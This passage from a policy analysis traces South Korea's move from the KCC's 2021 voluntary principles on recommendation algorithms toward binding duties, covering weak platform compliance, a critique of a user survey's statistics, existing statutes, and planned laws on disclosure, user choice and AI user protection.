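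## From voluntary principles to binding duties

### Arguments over self-regulation

The KCC chose a voluntary code partly because recommendation technology was changing quickly. This is still a common argument for self-regulation, since a statute can take years to amend. Lee also argues that companies are in principle entitled to make their own decisions about their products and services, but accepts that platforms with enormous influence need some external control. That control could be legal rules set in advance, rights to explanation and objection afterwards, or self-regulation. Lee wants the choice to depend on what is feasible and on the competitiveness of Korean technology companies.

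The speed at which software changes is a good reason not to write a ranking formula into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because a rule that users must be able to turn off personalized ranking would still apply after the software changed. A voluntary code can also put a company that gives users more control at a disadvantage. If one video app adds a prominent off switch and its rivals do not, only that app loses advertising income.

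The main objection to the 2021 principles is that companies can ignore them without penalty and no outsider has to check compliance. Platforms' response to a more recent law suggests how much this matters. Since 7 July 2026, an amended Network Act, the law on online information services, has required large platforms to have their own policies against false information. 서 (2026) reports in *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출* that two months later, only one of the nine companies the regulator had designated, the forum site DC Inside, had submitted its policy and operating data. The other eight included Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Naver and Kakao. Kim Jong-cheol, the chair of the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, told the National Assembly that he had no adequate means of compelling them.

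Since so few companies responded under a statute, there is little reason to expect more from a code without statutory backing. However, the missing documents concerned false information rather than recommendation, and their absence does not prove that these companies lack policies.

### Evidence on compliance

It is unclear whether any platform changed its disclosures or settings because of the 2021 principles. The accounts by Cha, Baker McKenzie and Kim Hyun-kyung name no company that did.

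Comparing platforms' help pages and settings before and after June 2021 would be a first step in assessing the principles' effect, but even a clear improvement could have another cause. For example, since August 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not use profiling. A company that builds this option for Europe may also offer it in Korea.

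Park and Chai studied the ideas behind the principles from the users' perspective. They used a 2022 KISDI panel survey of people aged 15 to 69 who used a smartphone and the internet at least once a day. Of the 5,378 respondents, they kept the 3,947 who had used AI news recommendation.

KISDI had asked how far respondents agreed with statements about what providers should do. Park and Chai grouped the statements into four expectations and tested whether people with higher expectations also perceived more bias. Perceived bias is a user's belief that the news she receives is distorted or unfair, whether or not it is. They used a structural equation model, which estimates the links between several attitudes at once, each measured by a group of survey answers.

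| Expectation | What respondents thought providers should do | Coefficient | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Check content for risks and put right malfunctions or breaches of the law | 0.130 | 1.149 |
| Explanation | Tell users how the algorithm selects content and uses their data | 0.585 | 25.238 |
| Choice | Let users change how much unwanted content they see, and correct or delete their data | 0.684 | 1.880 |
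| Privacy | Protect users' personal information | 0.206 | 3.875 |

The coefficient for choice means that, with the other expectations held constant, perceived bias was 0.684 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of demand for choice. Park and Chai report all four results as statistically significant, but only two have t-values that reach the usual threshold of about 1.96. The t-value, which compares a coefficient with its uncertainty, is slightly below that threshold for choice and well below it for accountability.

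The coefficients also conflict with the article's table of correlations. Together they imply a correlation of about 1.10 between accountability and perceived bias, but the table lists 0.457, and no correlation can exceed 1. The study is therefore poor evidence that choice matters more than explanation. The correlations in the table are all positive, from 0.354 for explanation to 0.552 for choice and privacy, so users who expect more of providers probably do perceive more bias.

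Park and Chai think unmet expectations make users suspicious of the news they receive. But suspicion could equally cause the unmet expectations, since a reader who has noticed a slant in her news has good reason to want more control over it, and one survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

Park and Chai also compared perceived bias between groups of users. The average score was 3.57 among people who preferred automatic recommendations based on their clicks and 3.39 among those who preferred recommendations from experts or acquaintances. They read this as distrust of automation, which is odd because the group that perceived more bias is the one that prefers automatic recommendations. A second comparison, by how well people thought they could judge information, is unusable because the text and the table contradict each other on which group scored higher.

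These survey findings do not measure compliance, because respondents told KISDI what providers should do, not whether Naver had explained a recommendation or let them refuse one. Readers could also think a portal's news is biased even if it adopted all five practices, or notice nothing if it ignored them.

### Duties already in force

Three Korean statutes contain duties that resemble parts of the 2021 principles, but an ordinary content recommendation mostly falls outside them.

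Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, covers decisions that fully automated systems make by processing personal data. A person can refuse such a decision if it significantly affects her rights or duties, unless an exception applies, such as her consent. She can also request an explanation, and the organisation must publish its criteria and procedures. The right to refuse would typically cover an automatic rejection of a job application, but not a recommended cooking video, which a viewer can ignore without losing any right. The right to an explanation does not require a significant effect, so the viewer might try to use it instead. She would then have to show that recommending a video is a "decision" about her, which seems hard to argue.

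The AI Framework Act, also translated as the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI businesses to tell users in advance when a service uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and to label generated output. High-impact AI means systems in listed fields, such as healthcare and hiring, that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Software that picks existing articles or films for a user is normally neither generative nor high-impact. If a news portal also uses AI to summarize the articles it recommends, the Act requires it to label the summaries but not to explain why it recommended each article.

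Another gap in the labelling duty is that it binds AI businesses but not the social media and streaming platforms where generated content spreads. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (홍, 2026) reports this criticism from a legal seminar in November. A video app could therefore recommend an unlabelled AI-generated clip without breaching the duty if someone else made the clip.

The Telecommunications Business Act comes closer, because it already applies to platforms as value-added telecommunications businesses. In January 2026 the regulator published a guide to how this Act and the Network Act apply to AI services. Asia Economy's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Publishes User Protection Law Guide* reports that AI service providers must not harm users' interests and must notify them of important matters. Digital Today reports that the guide also covers the Act's provisions on compensating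 users. Neither article mentions content recommendation.

Past enforcement does not settle whether how a platform ranks videos counts as an "important matter". The examples in Shin & Kim's *KCC Announces its 2025 Action Plan* (2025) include exaggerated claims about paid memberships and unclear information about fees. The prohibition might also cover a platform that hid paid promotions among its recommendations, since this would mislead users about a commercial fact. Ordinary personalized ranking is harder to fit under the prohibition.

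The regulator also seems to think it needs more than the present law. At a parliamentary audit on 12 October 2026, the legislator Kim Woo-young complained that the commission, the content review body and the science ministry were passing responsibility for harmful algorithms to one another, and that the commission claimed to have no basis in current law. Kim argued that the commission's founding act already gave it a duty to protect users. *"방미통위가 AI 알고리즘 폐해 대응 나서야"* (박, 2026) reports that the chair accepted responsibility for reducing the harm but said the commission had to act under specific legislation. The chair's argument is stronger on penalties, because a general mission to protect users does not tell a company what it must do. The commission could still issue another voluntary code without new legislation.

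### Bills and planned laws

When the KCC announced its principles in June 2021, politicians and the government were already proposing compulsory disclosure. Lee describes proposals to make online marketplaces disclose their criteria for search and display, and to make news portals publish specific criteria for arranging articles. Another proposal went much further than the KCC's code and would have made internet companies submit their algorithms to the government. Any bills still pending lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. By October 2026, the proposals had not produced a general duty to explain recommendations, and the chair was still promising to support legislation on algorithmic transparency.

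The KCC's work plan for 2022 included a broader proposal of its own, the Online Platform User Protection Act. The Asia Business Daily reported that the act would cover relations between platforms, the businesses that use them and the public, and would give platforms responsibilities in proportion to their influence. The proposal did not become law.

In January 2025 the KCC announced an Online Service User Protection Act that partly overlapped with the 2021 principles. Shin & Kim describe it as modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, with provisions on illegal content, algorithmic transparency and user protection. The firm's Korean note, *『2025년 방송통신위원회 업무계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025), specifies that platforms would disclose their criteria for displaying content. The European law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of revenue for the largest platforms, but the KCC meant to adapt only parts of it to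 Korea, so the same maximum might not have applied.

There is no sign that this act has passed, and the regulator now appears to be pursuing its recommendation rules another way. *방미통위 1기 청사진 공개…방송·OTT 통합 법제 추진* (박, 2026) describes a programme to amend existing laws, which the commission presented on 30 September 2026. Platforms would have to explain how their recommendation algorithms work, and any major changes to them, in their terms of service and transparency reports. Users could decide whether to receive algorithmic recommendations and how the service makes them. The chair later named the Telecommunications Business Act and the Network Act as the laws to change. It is unclear whether the commission has formally dropped the separate act.

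These amendments would turn two of the 2021 practices, disclosure and choice, into duties. The change to choice could be the larger one. The 2022 commentary lets a platform argue that economic constraints excuse it from offering an off switch, but a right to decide whether to receive recommendations at all would seem to require one. The commission is more cautious about disclosure and does not intend to impose a blanket requirement that companies publish their algorithms, according to *플랫폼 의무 커진다* (Edaily, 2026), so the compromise over trade secrets would probably survive. The amendments were still plans in October 2026, and their effect will depend largely on how prominent the off switch has to be and what penalty applies.

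Two related proposals deal with particular harms. In July 2026 officials said they wanted to stop services from offering minors infinite scroll and autoplay without a guardian's consent (서, 2026, *방미통위 "청소년 무한 스크롤 제한 추진"*). A legislator was to introduce the bill. In September the National Assembly Research Service proposed an online safety act under which platforms would assess risks in advance and limit the recommendation of harmful material. It feared that the amended Network Act could lead platforms to remove too much, so it also wanted users to have a way to object (서, 2026, *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려*).

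The other law in the KCC's plan for 2025, the AI User Protection Act, is still under development and is now provisionally called the AI Service User Protection Act. On 11 September 2026 Ryu Shin-hwan, a member of the commission, said it would apply to AI services provided over information networks. Companies would have to give users certain information and include certain matters in their terms of service. Users would have rights of access and refusal and a say over the information they provide, as 박 (2026) reports in *방미통위, 'AI 이용자 보호법' 만든다*. Ryu favoured soft rules in general and legal ones where AI causes harm or carries a high risk. The programme published later that month lists the wider system of AI user protection as a medium- to long-term aim.

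A fuller outline followed at a policy debate on 30 November, described in 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*. Kwon Eun-jeong, the law professor who leads the research group on the act, presented duties for four types of AI:

- generative AI;
- conversational AI;
- relational AI, such as character chatbots;
- agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Recommendation services are not a separate type, but they might still come under the prohibitions proposed for all services, including a ban on distorting AI results to benefit the company or a third party. If the act covered recommenders, that ban could apply to a streaming service that passed off promotion of its own series as a personal recommendation. Breaches could lead to fines linked to revenue, and some serious ones could lead to criminal penalties.

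Kwon answers the old argument about fast-changing technology by proposing co-regulation. The statute would set users' rights and companies' minimum duties. Companies would have to meet those duties but could choose how, and industry codes would supply the technical standards. The government would approve the codes and evaluate how well companies protect users.

Industry speakers at the debate doubted that a new act should come first. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the AI company Wrtn Technologies, thought it unrealistic to fix each element of a service's design by law, and proposed trying voluntary rules first to see which parts need legislation. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association worried that service providers would be liable for technical features that only the model's developer can change. Kwon also wants to avoid duplicate regulation, and the outline would adjust duties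 for companies that have already taken equivalent measures under other laws. Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor who wants clear civil and criminal liability for AI developers, expected that consultation between ministries would by itself take years.
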